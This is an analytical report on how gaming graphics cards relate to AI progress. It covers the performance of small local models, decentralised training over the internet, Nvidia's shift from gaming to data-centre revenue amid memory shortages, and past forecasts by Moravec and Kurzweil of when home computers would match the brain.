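These smaller models do surprisingly well on benchmarks. In May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. It scored 61 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60 percent and 43 about eight months earlier. But a small model trained to copy a larger one's reasoning does best on questions like those it was trained on. It can store fewer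 facts than the larger model and is more likely to fail at unfamiliar tasks than these scores suggest.

### Better cards or better models

Home users can run better models partly because their graphics cards have more memory and partly because developers have improved models of a given size. The scores in Epoch AI's data make it possible to separate these two causes.

In June 2024, the best model within the study's size limit was Google's Gemma 2 27B. By August 2025, the limit had risen from about 27 to 40 billion parameters with the move to the RTX 5090. The difference between the best model under the new limit and the best under the old one is what the larger card added:

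| Measure | Best in June 2024 | Best up to 27 billion parameters, August 2025 | Best up to 40 billion parameters, August 2025 | Share of gain from the larger card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 36% | 68.9% | 74% | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57% | 77% | 82% | 20% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 20 | 49 | 53 | 12% |
| LMArena | 1,286 | 1,363 | 1,382 | 20% |

On all four measures, better models account for 80 to 88 percent of the improvement. A user who kept an RTX 4090 throughout would have got most of this improvement by downloading new models.

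This estimate counts only the extra memory. The RTX 5090 is also faster, which shortens the wait for long reasoning, and some of the new models score well only because they reason at length. But the test compares the best available models, and developers choose model sizes to suit their customers. If more people owned 24 GB cards than 32 GB ones, some developers may have put more effort into models for the smaller card.

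Much of the gain from better models came from data-centre computing. Epoch AI points to distillation and to the growth in training compute for open-weight models. It also found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models were trained on 20 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data per parameter.

That rule gives the best result for a fixed amount of training compute, but a developer who expects people to run a model on small cards has a reason to ignore it. The developer has to spend more on data-centre chips to train a small model for longer than to train a larger one to the same standard. But the small model needs less memory to run, so users can buy cheaper cards.

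### Why the largest developers stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that a falling price for a given capability need not threaten the companies that spend most, because cheaper computing and better methods have two effects at once. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance.

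They write performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money invested in training, fₕ turns money into operations and fₐ turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. If all developers benefit equally, the ones who spend most will still have the best models and will usually be the first to reach any new capability.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall greatly within a few years, which lets more people train one. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

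Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $1 million. Chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so each dollar goes about 4.5 times as far every year. The smaller developer can match the larger one's first model after

ln(1,000) / ln(4.5) ≈ 4.6 years.

By then, the larger developer can train with 1,000 times as much effective compute as at the start, even if it still spends $1 billion. If its spending also grows 3.5-fold a year, as spending at the frontier has, its lead grows from 1,000-fold to more than 300,000-fold.

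According to Pilz and colleagues, leaders may increase their advantage by keeping new methods secret or designing their own chips, while a performance ceiling shrinks it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits reached over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. The leaders then had almost nothing to gain, so everyone else caught up. Home models may already be close to such a ceiling for many everyday uses, such as tidying up an email. But in direct contests, such as automated trading, even a slightly better model can win most of the profit.

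Home users don't need to train a model themselves if its developer publishes the parameters. In the example above, the smaller developer needed 4.6 years, but the models that run on gaming cards trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months because someone else has paid for the training. Pilz and colleagues recognise this route and note that nobody can take back a published model. The short lag depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models. If they stopped, the models already on people's computers would keep working but fall further behind the frontier.

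The lag also matters for safety, since leading developers are likely to discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and companies should use the time before these capabilities spread to prepare defences. They have only 6 to 12 months before the capabilities reach gaming cards, and less before they reach companies with servers.

### Training on one gaming card

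Training a model takes much more memory than running it. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. At that rate, an 8 GB card has room for at most half a billion parameters and an RTX 5090 for two billion. Training also has to store intermediate results, which lowers these limits.

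Speed also limits which models a home computer can train. In the mode that developers normally use for training, an RTX 5090 can do at most about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, it would do about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its best language model of 2019. The card would need about 10,000 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4.

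Adapting an existing model is much easier than training one from scratch. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA, a method that stores the original model at 4 bits per parameter and trains only a small set of added parameters. They adapted a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB gaming card in less than 12 hours. This lets people change a model's style or teach it a specialised task, but most of its abilities still come from the original training.

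### The combined power of home computers

Home computers together have an enormous amount of computing power. Valve last published a figure for Steam's monthly users in 2021, when it had 132 million. Assume 150 million gaming PCs now, with an average speed of 25 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about that of an RTX 3060 in training:

150 million × 25 trillion = 3.75 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Epoch AI's sales data imply that data centres had roughly 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, they would have about 40 million by late 2026, or 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. Gaming PCs would then have about a tenth as much computing power as AI data centres. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of two, but data centres are clearly ahead. At the same growth rate, data centres would have had only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in late 2023, so gaming PCs may have had as much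 computing power as all AI chips at that time.

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's top model of July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Gaming PCs running at 30 percent of their peak speed could do that many in about five days if they could work together perfectly.

Only a small fraction of owners would take part, though. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in April 2020, after many new volunteers joined during the pandemic. That is less than a thousandth of the total above, and at that speed the computation used to train Grok 4 would take nearly seven years. Protein simulation is also much better suited to volunteers' computers than training is, because each computer can work on its own piece for hours without exchanging data with the others.

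### The cost of exchanging updates

In ordinary training, all the chips have to combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the gradient takes up 20 GB at 16 bits. Sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes

20 billion × 8 / 100 million = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The computer then has to download the combined result, which takes another 27 minutes. Many connections upload more slowly than they download, and at 20 megabits a second the upload alone would take over two hours.

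If an RTX 5090 had enough memory for this model, it could process 8,192 tokens between exchanges in about 8 seconds. It would then sit idle for 53 minutes during the exchange, so it would be computing about 0.25 percent of the time.

The card does not have enough memory, and frontier models are far larger. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes 16 trillion bytes of memory, as much as 500 RTX 5090s have. These cards would have to pass intermediate results to one another during every training step. If each token's result is a list of 8,192 16-bit numbers, each card has to send the next one 134 MB for a batch of 8,192 tokens. Sending that takes 11 seconds in the forward pass and another 11 in the backward pass, while each card needs less than 2 seconds for its share of the arithmetic.

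In *Protocol Models* (2025), Sameera Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis Research reduced this traffic by compressing the results passed between parts of a model by up to 100 times. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters over links as slow as 80 megabits a second and matched the results of ordinary training. This is strong evidence that a model can be split across slow connections, though a frontier model would have to pass results between its parts many more times than an 8-billion-parameter model does.

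The critical batch size also limits how many computers can help. If a batch is about 17 million tokens and each machine processes 8,192, about 2,000 machines fill it. If the model is split over 500 RTX 5090s, each group of 500 acts as one machine, so about a million cards fill the batch. Volunteers with smaller cards would have to form much larger groups, and if one person in a group turned off their computer, the rest would have to wait or find a replacement.

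### Training with fewer exchanges

The exchanges don't have to happen after every step. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It works as follows:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each worker trains its copy separately for several hundred steps.
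3. Each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends that difference to the others.
4. The workers average the differences, and treat the average as if it were the gradient of one large step.
5. Everyone starts again from the updated model.

The fourth step uses momentum, carrying over part of the movement from previous rounds. Simply averaging the parameters works less well, because the copies have moved in different directions and some of their progress cancels out.

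DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, using eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. But the largest model had only 400 million parameters, and increasing the number of workers from 8 to 64 brought little further improvement. The method solves much of the communication problem but can't make good use of millions of separate computers.

An RTX 5090 takes about 65 minutes to train the 10-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. If each exchange takes 53 minutes, the card would be working 55 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent. Storing the updates at 8 bits instead of 16 would raise this to 71 percent. Each worker still has to hold a complete copy of the model, so projects using the method have mostly relied on servers with data-centre chips.

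### Decentralised training so far

The first large demonstration was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect released in November 2024. The company trained it on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100 chips. The servers worked separately for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then exchanged 8-bit updates. With servers around the world, the exchange took about 8 minutes, so the chips were busy 83 percent of the time. When all the servers were in the United States, the chips were busy 96 percent of the time.

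INTELLECT-1 shows that a model can be trained over ordinary internet links between continents. But its training used no consumer chips and took only about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 300 times fewer than GPT-4 and 8,000 times fewer than the estimate for Grok 4.

A larger run in 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using nearly 5 × 10²³ operations. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training, and the project paid contributors in a cryptocurrency. Contributors again needed servers with data-centre chips, so companies and wealthy enthusiasts could take part but ordinary gamers could not.

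In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 but was still about a thousand times less than that used in frontier runs. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

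The early shared projects were tiny, and a small project can grow 20-fold by attracting a few dozen more servers. Another thousandfold increase is unlikely because contributors would need to own as many chips as the largest AI companies and lend them to a shared project instead of renting them out. Better methods can reduce the traffic between chips, but the project would still need that many chips.

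Large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. In another 2025 analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over about two dozen American sites and concluded that it was technically feasible. This fits the pattern that Pilz and colleagues describe, since a method that lets small groups train larger models also lets the largest developers get around limits on the power supply at any one site.

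Reinforcement learning is a more promising use of volunteers' computers. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a problem, which other computers then score and use to train the model. The machines that produce the attempts only need to download new parameters from time to time and send back text, rather than exchange gradients. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it released in May 2025. Contributors around the world generated the attempts, and a central group of chips did the training.

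Sending out each new version of INTELLECT-2, about 62 GB, took 14 minutes at an average speed of 590 megabits a second. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, it would have taken 83 minutes. At 16 bits, the model needs about twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so a volunteer would have needed several gaming cards. INTELLECT-2 did slightly better on mathematics and programming tests than Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the model it started from, but most of its ability came from Alibaba's original training. For INTELLECT-3, which came out that November, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 data-centre chips.

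## Who pays for chip development, gamers or data centres

For most of Nvidia's history, people who bought graphics cards for their PCs paid for its chip development. Data-centre revenue passed gaming revenue for good in spring 2022, and by autumn 2026 it made up 93 percent of the company's sales. Gaming cards now compete with AI accelerators for memory and factory space, which usually go to the accelerators.

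### Spreading a fixed cost

A chip designer spends a large part of its money before it sells anything. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told CNBC in 2024 that developing the Blackwell generation had cost about $10 billion. If F is the development cost, n the number of chips sold and c the cost of making each one, the company breaks even at a price of

price = c + F/n

Suppose a chip costs $500 million to develop. Spread over 10 million gaming cards, that cost adds $50 to the price of each card. A company that sold the chip only to 50,000 scientists would have to add $10,000 to each. But if the scientists can use the gaming card, they pay the same $50 as everyone else. This is how AlexNet's designers could buy two of the fastest chips of their day for about $500 each.

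Gamers also helped pay for the CUDA software, because Nvidia built support for it into all its gaming cards, although most owners never wrote a CUDA program. Huang said in a 2023 speech that the cost of CUDA had hurt the company's profits for years, so shareholders paid for part of it too.

### Nvidia's revenue since CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Its annual report for fiscal 2008, which ended in late January 2008, shows revenue of $4.1 billion. About $2.5 billion of that came from graphics chips for PCs and $0.6 billion from professional products, which included its first cards for scientific computing.

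Nvidia later began to report gaming and data centres separately. The table's figures come from its annual reports, except for fiscal 2026, where the data-centre figure comes from Nvidia and the gaming figure from TweakTown. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Gaming | Data centres | All revenue | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
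| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 12.9 |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 18.5 |

In fiscal 2016, gaming could have paid for all of Nvidia's research. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 56 percent. At that margin, gaming brought in about $1.6 billion in gross profit, while research cost $1.3 billion. Data centres brought in about $0.2 billion, enough to pay for a seventh of the research.

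"Gamers" is a loose name for these customers. Many of the PC chips sold in 2007 went into office and home computers. Engineers and film studios paid more than their share, because they bought workstation cards that used the same chips but sold at much higher margins. Some of the gaming revenue of 2017 and 2018 came from people who used the cards to mine cryptocurrency. In 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had failed to tell investors how much mining contributed to its gaming sales.

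Nvidia's data-centre revenue first passed its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020, when data centres brought in $1.75 billion and gaming $1.65 billion. About 30 percent of the data-centre total came from Mellanox, a maker of network equipment that Nvidia had just bought. Without Mellanox, gaming would still have been ahead. Gaming led again for the next six quarters.

Nvidia's data centre revenue overtook its gaming revenue for good in the quarter to 1 May 2022, at $3.75 billion against $3.62 billion, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gaming revenue fell 44 percent the next quarter, as the pandemic boom in PC sales and demand from cryptocurrency miners ended, so the gap would have opened even without a surge in AI spending.

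### The position in late 2026

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The other $8.2 billion came from "Edge Computing", a category Nvidia (2026) introduced in May that covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile phone networks. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) shows that, in eight quarters Nvidia reported both ways, Edge Computing revenue equals the sum of the four older categories outside data centres.

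Nvidia now reports gaming revenue only as part of its Edge Computing category, but earlier figures suggest an upper limit. A year before the latest quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported gaming revenue of $4.3 billion, about three-quarters of what now counts as Edge Computing. If that proportion had held, gaming would have brought in about $6.1 billion in the latest quarter, or 5 percent of all revenue. The true share is probably lower. PC Gamer's *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming* puts gaming revenue at $3.7 billion for the quarter to January 2026, already less than two-thirds of the category. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026) attributes the category's latest growth to workstations and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines.

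Gamers no longer bring in enough to pay for Nvidia's research. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research, while Edge Computing had revenue of $6.4 billion. S&P Global (2026) estimates a gross margin of 58 percent on gaming for the following quarter. Nvidia doesn't publish that number, so it is only a rough guide, but at that margin Edge Computing made a gross profit of about $3.7 billion, or 59 percent of research spending. Data centres made about $57 billion, nine times research spending.

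### How gaming cards and accelerators diverged

Nvidia's early data-centre cards used the same chips as its gaming cards. The split began in 2016 with the P100, a chip that Nvidia never put in a GeForce card, as it calls its gaming cards. The RTX 5090 and the B200 both belong to the Blackwell generation, but they are different chips:

| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB of GDDR7 | Up to 192 GB of HBM3E |
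| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB a second | 8 TB a second |
| Link to other chips, each way | 64 GB a second | 900 GB a second |
| 16-bit speed in training | 210 trillion FLOP/s | About 2,500 trillion FLOP/s |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | $30,000 to $40,000 |

Graphics cards usually use GDDR memory, whose chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, uses stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of wires. HBM transfers much more data per second but costs more to make. AMD was the first to sell it, in a gaming card in 2015, but later went back to GDDR for gamers because of the price.

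Owners of the RTX 3090, released in 2020, could join two cards with NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Nvidia also removed this connector from its next generation of gaming cards, which can exchange data only through the PC's slots. This makes little difference to games, which almost never use two cards, but it makes large clusters of gaming cards much worse at training.

In December 2017 Nvidia also added a clause to the licence for GeForce drivers, the software its gaming cards need to run, saying that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for cryptocurrency. Nvidia argued that it had not designed the cards for the heat and constant use of a data centre, which was true, and said it did not intend to stop small research projects. But the clause also protected a large difference in price between gaming and data-centre cards. A GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card,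 cost $699 at the time. A V100, made for data centres, cost roughly ten times as much but was far less than ten times as fast at most jobs.

The B200 price in the table is the one Huang gave CNBC in 2024 for a Blackwell chip. On these figures, the gaming card offered about 105 billion training operations per second per dollar, and the B200 about 71 billion. Data-centre buyers paid more per operation because they needed the memory and the links, and because the licence barred them from using the cheaper gaming cards.

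Governments have had to decide whether to treat the best gaming cards as gaming products or as AI hardware. American export rules from October 2022 did not restrict gaming cards. A year later, the Commerce Department extended its controls to any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. That included the RTX 4090, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. It did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090 can do 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a score of about 6,700. The Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, scores 4,750. Nvidia cut only the card's AI speed and kept its graphics performance almost the same, which is strong evidence that American officials were treating the card as AI hardware.

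### The memory shortage

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's working memory, including HBM, GDDR and the ordinary memory in PCs. The different types share factory capacity. Micron estimates that HBM takes about three times as much capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte of HBM that goes into an accelerator displaces about three gigabytes that could have gone into PCs. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

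Nvidia both contributes to this shortage and suffers from it. Its commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Manufacturing Dive reports that Nvidia expects demand for its products to exceed supply until at least early 2028.

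Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February 2026 that the supply of gaming cards would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters (Sophia, 2026, *Nvidia expects gaming chips shortage to last until year-end*). Sophia also reports that memory makers were giving priority to data centres because margins there are higher.

By May the problem had partly moved from supply to demand. Wccftech's *NVIDIA moves gaming segment under edge computing* quotes Nvidia as saying that high prices for memory and whole systems had slowed sales to PC buyers.

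The more specific claims about what Nvidia has cut come from leaks. In January, a post on a Chinese industry forum said that three cheaper cards with 8 or 12 GB of memory would make up about 75 percent of GeForce supply that quarter. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* (2026) stresses that this was unconfirmed. ASUS, which builds cards with Nvidia's chips, confirmed part of the story. It first suggested that the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti had been discontinued, then said it would keep selling the card but that memory shortages had temporarily reduced production.

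The leak is plausible because a company short of memory can build two 8 GB cards with the memory needed for one 16 GB card. It also fits the Steam survey for November 2026, where the most common card was the RTX 5070, one of the three cards. But this is weak support, since mid-priced cards outsell expensive ones anyway.

A bigger claim followed on 10 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* describes a notice from an unnamed factory, which a leaker had posted online. According to the notice, Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s, and a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 would become its top gaming card. A second leaker agreed, but Tom's Hardware calls the claim unverified, and Nvidia had announced nothing.

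If the report is true, the obvious reason is that Nvidia also uses the RTX 5090's chip in a workstation card that sells for more than four times the price. That card, the RTX PRO 6000, has 96 GB of memory and cost about $8,500 at launch. AI developers are among its main buyers.

### What the RTX 5090 is worth at street prices

According to HotHardware, the RTX 5090 had been almost impossible to find at $1,999 since its release, so its high price predates the worst of the memory shortage. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* reports that it was selling for over $4,000 by late May 2026. The $9,400 price that УНІАН reported later is much less reliable, because it comes from a single article about the Steam survey and may apply only to the last few cards from resellers.

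The price changes the long-run comparison with the GTX 580 a great deal:

| Price of the RTX 5090 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | Gain over the GTX 580 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,999 (launch, January 2025) | 52 billion | 17× | 3.5 years |
| $4,000 (May 2026) | 26 billion | 8× | 5.1 years |
| $9,400 (one report, 2026) | 11 billion | 3.5× | About 9 years |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation; if they were, the gain at $4,000 would be about 12-fold. Even so, a buyer in May 2026 got half as much speed per dollar as someone who bought an RTX 4090 at its launch price in 2022.

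Gaming cards have also lost their old price advantage over data-centre chips. At $4,000, the RTX 5090 offers about 52 billion 16-bit operations a second per dollar in training, less than the 71 billion that the B200 offered at the price Huang gave in 2024. This comparison understates the B200's cost, because companies have to buy it in servers that cost much more than the chips alone, and its price may also have risen. Even so, a student training a network can no longer assume that the top gaming card is good value.

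The RTX 5090 alone is a poor guide to the whole market. It has more memory than any other GeForce card, so it is the card that people running AI at home most want, and its price probably reflects AI demand more than the price of an 8 GB card does.

### The argument that specialised chips harm general-purpose ones

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth predicted a split of this kind in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). They argued that general-purpose processors had improved for decades because better chips attracted more users, whose purchases paid for the next improvement. Specialised chips break this cycle when they draw some of those users away. Fewer buyers then have to cover the same fixed costs, so improvement slows, which gives more users a reason to leave.

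Whether a user should switch depends on how long a specialised chip stays ahead. If it is k times faster than a general-purpose chip, and general-purpose chips improve at a rate g each year, they catch up after

ln k / ln(1 + g) years.

Thompson and Spanuth used processor improvement rates of 48 percent a year for the fast period and 8 percent for the slower period that followed. A chip with a twofold advantage over those processors would lose it in 1.8 years at the faster rate, which is barely enough time to design a chip, and in nine years at the slower rate. They calculated that a chip with a hundredfold advantage would need about 83,000 sales to be worth developing at the faster rate, but only about 15,000 at the slower one.

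In the original argument, the CPU was the general-purpose chip and graphics processors were specialised. The argument fits the later split between gaming cards and AI accelerators just as well. AI companies used to buy chips whose development gamers had paid for, but they now buy chips designed for AI. Meanwhile, the latest gaming cards have barely improved in speed per dollar.

But gamers are short of hardware because data centres outbid them for memory and factory capacity. That doesn't seem to be the cause Thompson and Spanuth described, in which the people left behind buy too little to pay for new designs. Gamers spent a record $16 billion on Nvidia's products in fiscal 2026. At a 58 percent margin, that leaves about $9.3 billion, more than Nvidia's research budget two years earlier, so gaming could still pay for its own chips. New memory factories could ease this kind of shortage, but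 they wouldn't reverse a loss of customers.

CPUs are an even clearer exception. The boom in server processors has made the general-purpose market grow quickly, although it was expected to shrink.

### What consumers get back

Data-centre spending also pays for technology that later reaches home computers. Tensor cores appeared in data-centre chips in 2017 and in gaming cards in 2018. Games use them for DLSS, in which the card draws each frame at low resolution and a neural network fills in the detail. Without DLSS, many new games would run much more slowly. Nvidia also adapts open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen to run well on its gaming cards.

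Most new laptops have a neural processing unit, or NPU, a small block of circuits for running neural networks with little power. Microsoft requires Copilot+ PCs to have one capable of 40 trillion operations a second. NPUs are useful for jobs that run all the time, such as blurring the background in video calls. They help much less with running chatbots, because a laptop's memory can't supply data fast enough to keep the NPU busy.

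CPU buyers benefit more directly from data centre spending. From 2019, AMD built most of its desktop and server processors from the same small pieces of silicon, each with up to eight cores. A cloud company that buys server chips therefore helps pay to develop the cores in a gaming PC.

Graphics chips may also move back towards shared designs. In 2025, Nvidia and Intel agreed to jointly develop several generations of data-centre and PC products linked by NVLink. AMD separated its gaming and data-centre graphics designs around 2020 but announced in 2024 that it would merge them again, partly so that software written for one would also run on the other.

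## Forecasting AI from the price of home computing

In 1998, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted that home computers would match the human brain's computing power before 2030. Three years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain was 200 times more powerful than Moravec thought, but still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2023. A gaming graphics card reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in January 2025, and no home computer is close to Kurzweil's. Neither forecast helps much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because developers train models in data centres, where spending and better algorithms have mattered more than the price of chips.

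### From the brain to a date

The argument needs an estimate of the brain's speed, B, the speed that a fixed sum buys today, P, and the time that P takes to double, T. Computers then match the brain after

T × log₂(B / P) years.

If B is a million times P, P must double about 20 times to reach B. That takes 20 years if P doubles every year and 50 years if it doubles every two and a half years. A tenfold error in the brain estimate matters less than this difference in doubling time, since it adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, also asked how much anyone was likely to pay for the hardware.

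Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so the brain's speed is

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played as well as an ordinary computer doing 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but had no separate measurement of it, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

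Computers seemed to be doubling in performance every 12 months, and Moravec expected a machine with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He had been too optimistic before. In the 1970s he estimated that the brain performed only about 10¹² operations a second, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that engineers could close the millionfold gap between computers and the brain in ten years.

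Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections between brain cells instead:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶.

He expected $1,000 to buy this around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he wrote that personal computers would reach this level "by around 2020". He was counting the simple calculations in neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ but kept the date. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹.

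### When gaming cards reached these speeds

| Brain estimate (operations a second) | First gaming card to reach it | Launch price | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (Moravec, 1970s) | Radeon HD 4850, June 2008 | $199 | 32-bit |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | RTX 2080 Ti, September 2018 | $999 | 16-bit |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | RTX 5090, January 2025 | $1,999 | 32-bit |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | None by late 2026 | – | – |
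| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2001) | None by late 2026 | – | – |

Moravec's forecast of speed was very good. His $1,000 was worth about $1,950 by January 2025, enough to buy about 102 trillion 32-bit operations a second at the launch price of the RTX 5090 graphics card. That figure is generous, because the price excludes the rest of the computer and the card soon sold for twice as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* also finds that AI training typically achieves only 20 to 70 percent of a chip's peak speed. But Moravec allowed until 2030, which left about five more years for his forecast to come true.

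The speed came from the graphics card. The computer's main processor, even with eight good cores, is roughly 40 times too slow.

Moravec also forecast memory, but that forecast failed. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 terabytes, and he expected computers to continue to have about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, about 3,000 times less than his estimate for the brain. When people run AI at home, memory limits the card long before arithmetic does.

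Kurzweil was too optimistic even on generous assumptions. For $1,000 in 2001 money, the RTX 5090 offers about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4 bits. His 2001 figure was 13 times that, and his 2005 figure was about 7 times that. At 32 bits, the card falls short of the 2001 figure by a factor of 210.

His main mistake was assuming too short a doubling time. His formula, fitted to twentieth-century computers, implied that performance per dollar would be doubling every 11 months by 2023, but for graphics processors it has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, home computers would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2034 at 4-bit precision or 2044 at 32-bit precision, and later at recent street prices.

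### Whether intelligence followed

The RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 5090 both reached 10¹⁴ operations a second, but the AI they could run at launch was very different. In September 2018, one of the best language models was OpenAI's first GPT, with 117 million parameters. It could continue a paragraph but couldn't reliably answer a question. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model that fits on an RTX 5090 and scored 62 percent on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The newer card's larger memory helped, but no comparable model existed in 2018.

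Kurzweil treated the two premises separately. He called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but the software was more controversial. He forecast human-level intelligence for 2029, six years after his date for the hardware, and still defends the 2029 date in talks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*.

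Moravec argued that AI had stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' programs kept running on computers that executed about a million instructions a second, even as computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Once researchers got faster machines, programs began to read text and recognise speech. The history of AlexNet supports his argument. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's hardware or on the most powerful hardware any researcher could use. Progress in language models has depended on the most powerful hardware.

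Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when real ones were plentiful and cheap. In the same essay, he predicted that "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would do the training, and that makers would copy the result into every robot. This answers his objection, because a training run that can supply millions of users is worth far more than $20 million. Home users get their models this way today, but his ratio was much too low. The 100,000 H100s that xAI installed in its Colossus data centre in 2024 have about 470,000 times the training speed of an RTX 5090.

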